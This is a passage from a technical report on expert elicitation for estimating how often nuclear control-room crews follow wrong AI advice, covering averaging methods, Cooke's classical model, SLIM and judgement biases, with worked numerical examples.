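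The same mistake would be easy to make with f, and hard to notice. Suppose an expert believes that a quarter of crews would follow wrong advice, but also allows for the advice being wrong on only 1% of demands. The expert would answer "two or three in 1,000". The analyst would then enter f as 0.0025 and multiply by the AI error probability, w, a second time, making the contribution from automation bias a hundred times too low.

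Counting crews also makes the question more concrete. The NRC recommends asking about things that someone could observe, and an instructor can picture crews stopping pumps more easily than a probability of 0.25. The number of crews is large so that chance has little effect on the answer. If f is 0.25, chance would typically move the count by about 14 crews in 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points. With 20 crews, it would move the count by about two, or 10 percentage points, and an expert might widen the range to allow for that.

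Because "follow" means stopping the pumps, f also counts crews that later notice the mistake and restart the pumps in time. If the analyst wants to account for these recoveries, the panel can estimate their share in a separate question.

### Asking for the three percentiles

Each expert gives three counts: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert sees a 1 in 20 chance that the true count is below the 5th percentile, a 1 in 20 chance that it is above the 95th, and an equal chance that it is above or below the 50th. These definitions avoid the words "best case", "worst case" and "most likely", which caused the trouble in the FLEX worksheet.

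The interviewer should ask for the two extremes before the middle value, because people who start with a best estimate tend to adjust too little from it. The NRC also describes a standard way to test a limit. If an expert gives 600 crews as the upper limit, the interviewer says that the true number has turned out to be 690 and asks for an explanation. If the expert easily thinks of one, such as crews having gone years without seeing the system fail, the limit was probably too low.

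Suppose the expert settles on 80, 250 and 600, giving f values of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.60. With the earlier illustrative values of 0.01 for the unaided HEP and 0.1 for the probability of rejecting correct advice, the AI would do more good than harm if its advice was wrong on fewer than 10%, 3.5% or 1.5% of demands respectively. The expert's uncertainty would therefore matter little for a system that is wrong on 1% of demands, but a great deal for one that is wrong on 3%.

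The interviewer can then check whether the expert believes these numbers. An f of 0.25 means that about 5 crews in 20 would stop the pumps. An instructor who would be astonished to see that in a training session should lower the estimate. To avoid the flaw in the FLEX project, the integrator should also draw a curve through the three values, show it to the expert and adjust it until it matches what the expert thinks.

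The worksheet needs space for each expert's reasons and supporting evidence. The experts should receive the control-room experiments and the studies from medicine, aviation and the military, with notes on who took part and how often the advice was wrong. If one expert relies on the mammography experiment and another on the West Point cadets, much of their disagreement may come from that choice. Discussing which study's conditions are closer to those in a control room is more productive for the panel than arguing about the final number.

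One number will not cover every situation, so the panel should answer the same question again with a single condition changed. The most important change is probably a faulty gauge that agrees with the wrong advice. Other versions could shorten the time available or have the advice appear only after the crew has made its own diagnosis. To complete the set a PSA needs, the panel would also answer for crews with no advice and crews with correct advice. But two settings each for the gauges, the time available and when the advice appears already make eight combinations, and the FLEX panel ran out of time with far fewer new ideas to absorb. It is better to examine four or five cases properly, chosen for their effect on the accident frequency.

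### Who is an expert on a system nobody has used?

No one has years of experience with AI advice during reactor accidents. The FLEX panel had a similar problem, so the NRC chose people who knew related subjects: procedures, training, equipment and how operators behave outside the control room. For f, the related knowledge is divided among groups that seldom work together.

| Group | Relevant knowledge | Suggested role in estimating f |
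| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed operators and simulator instructors | How crews treat procedures, alarms and gauges that disagree | Proponents |
| Human factors researchers | How people respond to wrong automated advice in experiments | Proponents |
| AI engineers | Which errors the software makes and how it presents them | Resource experts |
| Human reliability analysts | How the PSA will use the answer | Technical integrators |

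A panel of six would have three operators and three researchers. Operators have seen hundreds of simulator sessions, but few or none with an AI adviser, so a panel of operators alone might assume that a trained crew would always check the gauges. Researchers have seen people follow bad advice, but those people were mostly students and doctors, so a panel of researchers alone might underestimate how strongly procedures guide a crew.

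AI engineers are essential, because without them the panel might imagine errors that the software would never make. But engineers can know why a model fails without knowing whether a crew will believe it. Their own estimates belong in a separate elicitation of w, alongside those of specialists who can judge whether a recommendation is right for the plant. There, the operators could be the resource experts and describe the situations in which they would consult the system.

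In an NRC project on leaking valves, one panel answered questions ranging from valve mechanics to PSA modelling. Experts could skip questions outside their field, but most answered everything and afterwards rated their own expertise from 1 to 5. The project team and reviewers did not think this worked very well, and the project's report listed it as a possible source of bias. Separate panels for w and f would avoid much of this problem.

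Conflicts of interest also affect the choice of panel members. The developer wants to sell the system, and a plant that has already paid for it wants a low f. The NRC advises against eliciting estimates from employees of plants or licence applicants unless their knowledge is unique. Applied strictly, this advice would exclude most working operators. A reasonable compromise is to recruit recently retired operators and operators from plants with no plans to buy the system, and to publish every panel member's name and interests. The developer's engineers can still answer questions as resource experts, and the panel can challenge their answers.

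The hardest objection is that six people who have never seen such a system are only guessing, however carefully someone records their guesses. Elicitation can only gather existing knowledge. A narrow range of answers would be especially suspicious, because the six might all have read the same few studies. The NRC tells integrators to check that uncertainty is larger where there is less information, so integrators should ask more questions if all six give confident and similar answers about f.

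It would help if panel members used the system on a simulator and then watched recordings of a few crews who received wrong advice without warning. The recordings are needed because people who know that the advice is wrong cannot tell how convincing it would otherwise have been. They would also be the first real data on f. Even if all five of five recorded crews rejected the advice, the 95% upper bound on f would be 45%, so the panel would still need to estimate it.

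## Combining and scoring the experts' estimates

After an elicitation, the analyst has several estimates of the same quantity but needs a single distribution for the PSA. The obvious step is to average them, but different averaging methods can give results that differ by a factor of five or more.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Suppose one expert puts an HEP at 0.001 and another at 0.1. The arithmetic average is (0.001 + 0.1) / 2, or about 0.05. The geometric average is the square root of 0.001 × 0.1, which is 0.01.

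The case for the arithmetic average is that a PSA needs the expected number of failures. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, 1,000 demands will produce either 1 failure or 100, an average of about 50. The case against it is that the highest estimate largely determines the result. If five experts say 0.001 and a sixth says 0.1, the arithmetic average is 0.0175, more than 17 times what five of the six believe. The geometric average is 0.0022.

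Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, preferred the geometric average for small probabilities when one expert's answer is far above the rest, because one person should not determine the group's result. But the geometric average does not protect against an answer that is far too low. If five experts say 0.1 and one says 0.000001, the average falls to 0.015, and if any expert says zero, the average is zero.

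In the report that Brothers was reviewing, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008), a panel estimated how often reactor pipes of various sizes would break. The averaging rule affected the group's results more than anything else Tregoning and colleagues tested, including a correction for overconfidence. They used geometric averages, which NRC staff said at a public meeting were meant to stop one extreme answer from dominating. Arithmetic averages gave significantly higher mean frequencies, and Tregoning and colleagues declined to recommend one set of results for every use.

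Estimates of wrong-advice acceptance, f, are usually larger and closer together, but the choice of averaging rule can still affect whether an AI advisory system looks useful. If two experts put f at 0.05 and 0.5, the arithmetic average is 0.275 and the geometric average is 0.16. With the earlier values of 0.01 for the unaided HEP and 0.1 for correct-advice rejection, the break-even AI error probability is 3.2% with the arithmetic average and 5.4% with the geometric one. A system that is wrong on 4% of demands would therefore look harmful if the arithmetic average were used, but beneficial with the geometric average.

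The geometric average has another fault when probabilities are large. The same two experts put the probability of rejecting wrong advice at 0.95 and 0.5, which has a geometric average of 0.69. The averaged probabilities of following and rejecting the advice then add up to 0.85 instead of 1. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 0.19 for following and 0.81 for rejecting, which add up to 1. Brothers notes that the two methods give practically the same answer for small probabilities.

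### Averaging the ranges

Experts also give ranges, and averaging these percentile by percentile can hide a disagreement. Suppose one expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for f are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, and another's are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Averaging each percentile gives 0.16, 0.275 and 0.40. The resulting range, 0.16 to 0.40, excludes the first expert's entire range and the second expert's median. If the analyst averages the two probability distributions instead, the range is about 0.02 to 0.68, which includes both experts' medians.

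Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report how well averaging experts' percentiles worked in 33 elicitations that included questions with known answers. In 18 of them, the true values fell outside the resulting ranges, or to one side of the middle estimates, more often than chance would plausibly explain at the 5% level. The NRC's panel on portable emergency equipment also averaged its experts' percentiles, so its published ranges may be too narrow.

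Averages of these kinds always fall within the range of the individual answers, but sometimes the combined estimate should fall outside it. Brothers gives an example in which forecasters each see a 55% chance of rain and the starting assumption is 50%. If ten of them have independent evidence, the combined probability is nearly 90%. This reasoning would be dangerous for f, because a panel's members are likely to have read the same few studies, so their evidence would not be independent.

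Simple averages also treat every expert as equally good. Brothers doubted that the pipe-break panel's members were, since they knew about different things. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well.

### Cooke's classical model

The method is called the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing. Each expert answers seed questions as well as the questions the analyst needs answered. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the expert does not. The expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every question. These divide the possible answers into four bins, and over many questions the true values should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

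Take two experts who each answer ten seed questions:

| Where the true value falls | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5th to 50th percentile | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50th to 95th percentile | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Expert A's 90% ranges miss the true value twice in ten questions. Expert B's miss it six times. To measure how far each expert is from the expected shares, the analyst calculates the relative information, where s is the observed share in a bin, p is the expected share, and ln is the natural logarithm:

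I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

- Expert A: 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044
- Expert B: 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751

The analyst multiplies I by twice the number of questions, here 20, which gives 0.89 for expert A and 15.0 for expert B. If an expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, the product roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a product at least this large by chance, which is 0.83 for expert A and 0.0018 for expert B.

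Both examples come from *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021). The paper reports expert B's score as about 0.01, but its formula gives 0.0018. Expert A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because ten answers cannot be divided exactly in the expected proportions.

Experts also receive a lower calibration score if their estimates are consistently too high or too low. If all ten true values fell between an expert's 5th and 50th percentiles, every 90% range would contain the true value, but the score would be only 0.001 because every median estimate was too high.

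Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe an expert whose answers match expert A's except for four middle estimates, which happen to equal the true values exactly. This expert's answers are better, but the score drops to 0.39 because of how the formula assigns ties to bins. Ten questions are also too few for the chi-square distribution to be accurate. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

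### Information scores and weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span of all the experts' answers and extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst then compares each expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that span. For percentages, the span can be 0 to 100. The information score uses the same formula as before, but s is now the probability the expert assigns to each bin (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and p is the bin's share of the span.

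In the earlier example, an expert expected between 80 and 600 crews in 1,000 to follow wrong advice, with a middle estimate of 250. That expert would score 0.42. A more confident expert who answered 50, 100 and 150 would score 1.84.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. If experts A and B had information scores of 0.42 and 1.84, their products would be 0.35 and 0.0033, so A would receive 99% of the weight even though A gave much wider ranges. The weights usually depend mostly on calibration, because calibration scores can vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of ten.

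The model also has a cut-off, and experts whose calibration scores fall below it get no weight. The software tries each expert's score as the cut-off, combines the remaining experts' distributions, and scores each combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. It keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke and Goossens (2008) explain in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that the weights need some cut-off so that experts maximise their expected weight, over many questions, by stating what they really believe.

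### Do performance weights work?

Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels that had used seed questions. Performance weights did better than both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 of the panels, and equal weights did best in one. However, the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the results, which favours performance weights.

Colson and Cooke tested the method more fairly on 33 later studies. They set the weights using about 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the combined estimate on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.1% of the time.

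Weighting experts by their performance typically gave a combined score 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on new questions. In individual studies, the ratio ranged from 0.4 to 7.5.

Performance weights scored higher overall than equal weights because they gave narrower ranges. On new questions, their average calibration score was about three-quarters that of equal weights, while their information score, which rewards narrower ranges, was twice as high. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since calibration scores often differ by a factor of 10,000 among experts on the same panel. But the overall score is the product of the two, which assumes that a narrower range can make up for worse calibration. In a safety decision, a range that is too narrow may lead a plant to accept a system it would otherwise have rejected.

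Some evidence suggests that the middle estimates improve as well. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier test by Eggstaff and colleagues on 62 studies, in which the performance-weighted estimate was closer to the true value than the equally weighted one in 74% of predictions.

Other researchers had found weaker support for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and used the others to predict it. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that removing single questions is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one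 tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, so the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. If the analyst removes a head instead, the missing head gets the same low probability.

Clemen's more basic objection is that success on seed questions matters only if it predicts success on the real ones. Analysts usually cannot check whether it does, because they consult experts about things they cannot observe themselves. Cooke and Goossens accept the point and cite research in which experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field. Later simulations that randomly shuffled answers among experts suggest that differences in performance are more than luck. This is evidence that experts perform consistently across seed questions, but it helps only if those questions resemble the real ones.

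Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe also argue that expertise is too hard to measure and that any benefit from unequal weights isn't worth the extra cost. Another concern is that one expert can receive all the weight, as happened in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with no weight still contributes, because everyone's answers help set the span for each question. A recent study of railway workers shows that this influence can be large and unexpected.

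### Sixteen experts on Korean railways

In *Quantitative Assessment of Human Error Probabilities and PSF Multipliers for Railway*, Yang, Kang and Kim (2026) used the classical model to obtain basic HEPs and PSF multipliers for South Korean railways. Their 16 experts came from universities, research institutes, training agencies and field operations, and averaged 29 years' experience. An analyst met each expert in person and explained percentiles and common biases. The experts then answered two questionnaires, each with nine seed questions.

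The HEP questionnaire covered diagnosis and action for four kinds of worker:

| Task | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train operator, diagnosis | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0123 |
| Train operator, action | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0062 |
| Traffic controller, diagnosis | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| Traffic controller, action | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0035 |
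| Maintenance worker, diagnosis | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0028 |
| Maintenance worker, action | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0035 |
| Track worker, diagnosis | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0123 |
| Track worker, action | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0035 |

Four of the eight means are above their 95th percentiles, which is possible only if the top 5% of each distribution contains very large values. For diagnosis by maintenance workers, the top 5% would have to average about 0.05, or 50 times the 95th percentile.

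The likely cause is that the classical model spreads the top 5% of the probability evenly between the 95th percentile and the upper end of the span. Assuming a span from 0 to 0.1 for every question reproduces all eight published means almost exactly. With that span, the tail adds between 0.0025 and 0.003 to each mean. For diagnosis by maintenance workers, it accounts for 90% of the mean, which is 28 times the median. A PSA that used this mean would depend mostly on the upper end of the span, which could come from one expert's highest answer or from a limit the analysts set.

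This calculation works only if the analyst treats the published percentiles as one person's answers. A mixture of several experts' answers would normally have less regular percentiles and a mean that fits them less closely. The percentiles are also round numbers, such as 0.001 and 0.02. Both facts suggest that one of the 16 experts received all or nearly all of the weight for the HEPs. The experts' scores or weights would settle the question, but Yang and colleagues do not publish them.

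The multipliers do not have this problem, since every mean lies below its 95th percentile:

| PSF and rating | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload, poor | 2 | 6.4 | 36 | 14.5 |
| Workload, very poor | 4 | 14.1 | 56 | 23.4 |
| Equipment or interface, poor | 1.6 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Equipment or interface, good | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
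| Procedures, poor | 2 | 5.6 | 14 | 8.6 |
| Procedures, good | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Experience or training, poor | 2 | 4.4 | 13 | 7.2 |
| Experience or training, good | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Work process, poor | 2 | 6.8 | 28 | 12.1 |
| Work process, good | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Complexity, high | 1.6 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Complexity, very high | 3.2 | 5.6 | 28 | 11.9 |
| Communication, poor | 2 | 4.4 | 22 | 9.6 |
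| Environment, poor | 2 | 5.6 | 28 | 11.6 |

Very poor workload raises the HEP most, multiplying it by 23.4 on average. A poor interface, the condition closest to bad AI advice, multiplies it by 5.7, compared with 10 in SPAR-H.

A more serious weakness of both questionnaires is that the "true" answers to the seed questions were not observed error rates. For the HEPs, Yang and colleagues took three answers from the THERP handbook, which relies heavily on judgement, and six from RARA, the British railway method based on HEART. The multiplier answers came from RARA and studies that used it. Experts therefore scored well by agreeing with older methods, which gave an advantage to anyone who had studied them.

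If the older values are wrong, an accurate expert can get a low calibration score. Suppose that, of nine true values, four fall between the expert's 5th and 50th percentiles and five between the 50th and 95th, which gives a score of 0.57. If three of the handbook values are so low that they fall below the expert's 5th percentile, the analyst will count them as misses. With the other six split evenly between the two middle bins, the score drops to 0.05, and the expert could receive zero weight.

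### The Delft construction study

Ren, Nane and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors*, had better answers for their seed questions. They asked 14 experts about errors in the Dutch construction industry, and took the known answers to ten seed questions from surveys of Australian construction between 1982 and 1993. One seed question asked how often people would read the wrong value from a table if they did it 100,000 times. The real questions had the same format, so the experts could not tell which questions were seeds.

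These surveys measured errors, but they were decades old and came from another country. Ren and colleagues could find nothing closer, and they acknowledge that their seed questions are of the least desirable type, which concerns past results from a related subject instead of future results from the same one.

Seven experts assessed one set of factors, seven assessed another, and all 14 assessed the four factors common to both sets. Each expert estimated how each factor would change the error rate in a checking task with a basic human error probability of 0.0011. Poor fitness for duty had the highest median multiplier, 25.9, followed by poor organisation at 23.5. Good conditions had a much smaller effect. The most helpful, low complexity, had a median multiplier of 0.41.

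The medians are broadly similar to the Korean ones where the factors overlap. The multiplier for poor equipment is 6.4 in construction and 3.2 on railways, and the multiplier for poor communication is 6.1 in construction and 4.4 on railways. This similarity is weak confirmation, since both panels may share professional assumptions. Ren and colleagues also compared their results with 12 HRA methods and studies and found no consensus among them on the size of any effect.

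One of their factors, "blind trust", is close to automation bias. They described it as overconfidence or over-reliance on others, and its median multiplier was 9.8, with a range from 1.1 to 24.8. Trusting others but still verifying their work had a multiplier of 0.66. None of the 12 methods and studies had a comparable factor. An analyst could not use 9.8 for AI advice, because the question was about trust in other people and did not specify how often those people were wrong, which also affects the multiplier.

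The study also shows the risk of concentrating the weights on too few experts. With the optimised cut-off, one panel's results came from a single expert. That expert had declined to estimate how much low stress would help, so that question had no optimised result. Ren and colleagues used weights without the cut-off for their final results, so the other experts' estimates still counted.

### SLIM: ratings instead of probabilities

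Experts who find it hard to estimate probabilities may be better at comparing tasks. The Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM), developed for the NRC by Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (*SLIM-MAUD*, 1984), starts from such comparisons. Experts choose the PSFs that matter, give them weights that add up to 1, and rate every task on each PSF. A task's success likelihood index (SLI) is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight of its PSF.

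Suppose a panel rates how well conditions help a crew to reject wrong advice, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| PSF | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How easily the crew can check the gauges | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Time available | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Experience of seeing the system fail | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| SLI | | | 5.0 |

An SLI is not a probability. To convert it, the panel rates two anchor tasks whose HEPs are already known, and the analyst draws a straight line between them. According to *Quantification of Human Error Rates Using a SLIM Based Approach*, the line has the form:

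log(success probability) = a × SLI + b

The two anchors determine a and b. If one anchor has an SLI of 2 and an HEP of 0.1, and the other has an SLI of 8 and an HEP of 0.001, a task with an SLI of 5 is halfway between them. Its success probability is the square root of 0.9 × 0.999, or 0.948, so its HEP is 0.05. Some analysts fit the line to the logarithm of the HEP instead, which gives an HEP of the square root of 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01. The arithmetic and geometric averages of the two experts' estimates gave the same two answers, so analysts who use SLIM still have to choose a scale.

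SLIM also assumes that the experts can judge a factor's importance separately from its rating in a particular task. Errors in the anchors' HEPs also carry over into the estimates. On a logarithmic scale, correcting the safer anchor's HEP from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the estimate for the middle task from 0.01 to 0.03. Many "known" HEPs come from the same handbooks as the Korean seed answers.

### Seed questions for AI advice

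Hanea and Nane classify seed questions by subject and by whether the answer exists yet. They prefer questions on the same subject with answers that will arrive soon after the elicitation, because nobody can look those up. For f, the candidates might be:

| | Answer will arrive later | Answer already exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same subject | How many licensed crews follow wrong AI advice in planned simulator sessions | Unpublished counts from earlier simulator tests |
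| Related subject | Results of clinical trials now under way, or of the Illinois experiments on AI-driven maintenance | Published results from medicine and the military |

The NRC has unpublished counts of how often students accepted wrong output in its reactor simulator. These counts could supply several seed questions on different tasks and workloads. Because the students were not licensed operators, the questions would only partly match the subject of the experts' estimates.

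Published studies are the easiest source of seed questions, but the panel should read the research on automation bias before estimating f, and Hanea and Nane warn that the briefing must not contain the seed answers. An organiser would therefore have to leave some studies out of the briefing. Even then, the human factors researchers on the panel might remember the result of, say, the Swedish ECG study, while the reactor operators would have to guess. The researchers would then score better for having read the paper rather than for understanding control-room crews.

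Small samples create another difficulty. If a seed question asks how many of 20 crews followed wrong advice and an expert's median is one, zero is the only lower whole number the expert can give for the 5th percentile. Questions based on a few hundred responses, such as those in the NRC's student data, mostly avoid this problem.

It would also be hard to find enough seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel with up to 35 real questions. Suppose an overconfident expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With five seed questions, this expert has a 34% chance of missing at most one, which would look respectable. With 15, the chance of missing at most three, the same proportion, is only 9%.

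Adding questions helps less if they all measure the same tendency. The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, but an expert who overestimates how gullible people are would give estimates that are too high on nearly every question about f. The model would count that one mistaken belief as many separate errors. Including questions about how long crews take to check a gauge, or how often they notice an unexpected alarm, would broaden the test.

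The separate panel on the AI error probability, w, would need its own seed questions. Developers could supply unpublished simulator test results, such as the number of wrong recommendations in 500 runs with a faulty gauge. Even tests of an earlier version of the software could show which engineers judge its errors realistically. The developer's engineers would have to be excluded, since they might know the results.

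With only a handful of suitable seed questions, it would be safer to weight the experts equally, average their distributions, and publish each expert's score on them. The result would then not depend on a few lucky answers, and readers could still see whether the best-scoring experts gave noticeably different values of f.

### Anchors for AI advice

SLIM would need only two known values of f, which makes it attractive to a plant that can run only a few experiments. The plant could test 20 crews with wrong advice that is easy to check and another 20 with wrong advice that is hard to check, then ask experts to rate the situations in between.

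Suppose 2 of 20 crews follow the easy-to-check advice and 12 of 20 follow the harder-to-check advice. For a situation halfway between, interpolating the logarithm of f gives an f of 0.24, while interpolating the logarithm of the success probability gives an f of 0.40. The two anchors are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.01 to 0.32 and 0.36 to 0.81. A third experiment at the halfway point could show which interpolation fits better, but it would need more than 20 crews to reliably distinguish 0.24 from 0.40.

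## Known biases in experts' estimates

Averaging experts' estimates helps most when the experts make different mistakes, because an estimate of wrong-advice acceptance (f) that is too high partly cancels one that is too low. If all six members of a panel err in the same direction, the average will too. For each known bias, the analyst therefore needs to know how large it is and whether the whole panel is likely to share it.

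### Overconfidence

Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. They settle on an answer, think of reasons to believe it, and spend too little effort imagining how it could be wrong.

In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues measured overconfidence in a study for the Australian Department of Defence, which was considering an aircraft its forces had never flown and wanted to forecast how many it would lose. They asked engineers and other specialists 17 questions about the aircraft and scored them on 14 seed questions. The median expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for 5 of the 14, or 36%.

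The experts did this badly even with a question format meant to reduce overconfidence. They first gave the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best estimate, and finally their confidence that the range contained the true value. The researchers used this stated confidence to convert every range to a 90% range.

Averaging the experts' estimates improved them much more than discussion did. Before any discussion, the equally weighted average of nine experts' distributions gave ranges that contained the true value for 13 of the 14 questions (93%), though these ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. After the experts discussed the questions at a two-day workshop and privately revised their answers, eight of the nine improved, and their ranges contained the true value more often by a median of 18 percentage points. Six of the nine still failed the usual calibration test,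 and the average stayed at 93%.

These results come from one project and only nine people. Another 11 had looked up or already knew the answer to at least one seed question, some because they had opened links they had been instructed to avoid. But Hemming and colleagues note that two earlier engineering studies found similar overconfidence. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well, though only a strong relationship would have been detectable in such a small group.

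If errors follow a normal distribution, a range that contains the truth 36% of the time must be about 3.5 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Suppose an equally overconfident expert puts f between 0.20 and 0.31. Widening that range 3.5 times on the log-odds scale gives 0.11 to 0.49. With the earlier values of 0.01 for the unaided human error probability (HEP) and 0.1 for the probability of rejecting correct advice, the break-even AI error probability (w) is between 2.8% and 4.3% for the expert's range and between 1.8% and 7.6% for the wider one. A system that is wrong on 2.5% of demands therefore looks safely useful under the expert's range but not under the wider one.

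An analyst shouldn't apply the factor of 3.5 automatically, because a panel on f could be better or worse calibrated than the aircraft specialists. Averaging is safer, but it worked in the Australian study because the experts' narrow ranges lay in different places. If nine narrow ranges all lay in the same wrong place, their average would be narrow and wrong too.

### Anchoring and availability

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

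A panel on AI advice will see persuasive numbers that can act as anchors. For w, the obvious anchor is the developer's benchmark accuracy. An engineer who starts from a benchmark error rate of 1.4% and adjusts upwards for faulty gauges may stop well short of the real rate. For f, a likely anchor is the 6–11% quoted in clinical reviews, which measures a different quantity.

A number given in the question can also act as an anchor. The Australian questions gave the number of aircraft a foreign air force had lost to some cause, and experts were asked how many Australia would lose. They often answered in whole aircraft without realising how large a percentage change that implied. For example, if the foreign air force had lost five aircraft, an answer of six implied a 20% increase.

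Warning experts about anchoring, as the NRC advises, takes little effort, but it is safer to withhold the numbers until the experts have written down a first estimate. Organisers could also measure the effect of anchoring in a pilot with a larger group, since a panel of six is too small for this test. Half the group would read the West Point experiment first (an f of about 0.11) and half the mammography experiment (0.45 to 0.75), and the organisers would then compare the two halves' answers.

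Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, a review for the NRC, Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz (1982) describe a related finding that doctors tended to overestimate the probability of events with severe consequences, perhaps because they paid special attention to what they most wanted to avoid.

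Availability bias could make experts' estimates of f too high or too low. An instructor who vividly remembers a crew trusting a false reading may put f too high, while one who has never seen a crew receive wrong AI advice may put it too low. Experts may also overestimate w, because a chatbot's widely reported blunder is easier to recall than thousands of routine correct answers.

The natural way to counter this is to replace memories with counts that include the successes, such as the number of crews who received a misleading reading and the number who acted on it. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback, and in two studies that Stillwell and colleagues cite, their probabilities of rain or snow differed from the actual frequencies by only 0.028 to 0.044 on average. But they did only about as well as other experts when estimating quantities they did not routinely forecast. A panel might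 therefore become well calibrated on seed questions about alarms without getting any better at estimating f.

### Very small probabilities

Few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. *A Review of Expertise and Judgment Processes for Risk Estimation* (Boring, 2007) describes several ways people misuse a scale. Some give too many answers near the middle, while others use the extremes too often. People may also make fine distinctions in the part of the scale they know well and coarse ones elsewhere.

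Whether people give their estimates aloud or in writing can change the direction of the error. Stillwell and colleagues describe an experiment in which students estimated how likely a competitor's ship was to be heading for one port rather than another. On a graph of their answers against the true values, a slope of 1 would be ideal. Spoken answers had average slopes of 0.85 and 0.88, so they varied too little, while written answers had slopes of 1.3 and 1.1, so they varied too much. The experiment did not test tiny probabilities, which people have even less experience judging.

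This bias should affect f less than the other inputs, because f is probably between 0.1 and 0.75. It is more dangerous for w and for the unaided HEP, h. Suppose advice is wrong on 1% of demands, f is 0.3, and the true h is 0.001, but a panel that avoids very small numbers estimates h at 0.01. The analyst would conclude that the AI reduces the HEP from 0.01 to 0.004, when it would actually triple it, from 0.001 to 0.003.

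Boring argues for using training to prevent scaling biases, because correcting estimates mathematically afterwards does not remove the cause. Several studies in the 1982 review found little difference between experts and novices at estimating probabilities, and studies that did find a difference attributed it to knowledge of statistics rather than of the subject. Training in probability may therefore help reactor operators on a panel more than another briefing on the plant.

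Analysts can also avoid asking for very small numbers. For example, the panel could estimate how often the software is wrong when a gauge is faulty, rather than how often faulty gauges lead to wrong advice, and the analyst could take the frequency of faulty gauges from plant records. If the two figures were 0.05 and 0.02, the estimate for wrong advice due to faulty gauges would be their product, 0.001. However, the breakdown has to be a good one. Boring notes that SPAR-H's list of performance-shaping factors took ten years and three versions to develop.

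### Group pressure

Panel members may change their answers because a senior colleague disagrees, even if they have heard no better argument. Suppose five members privately put f at 0.30 and an experienced shift supervisor puts it at 0.05. The average is 0.26, and the break-even w is 3.4%. If the other five then move halfway towards the supervisor, the average falls to 0.15 and the break-even w rises to 5.6%. A system that is wrong on 4% of demands would become acceptable only because the five deferred to the supervisor.

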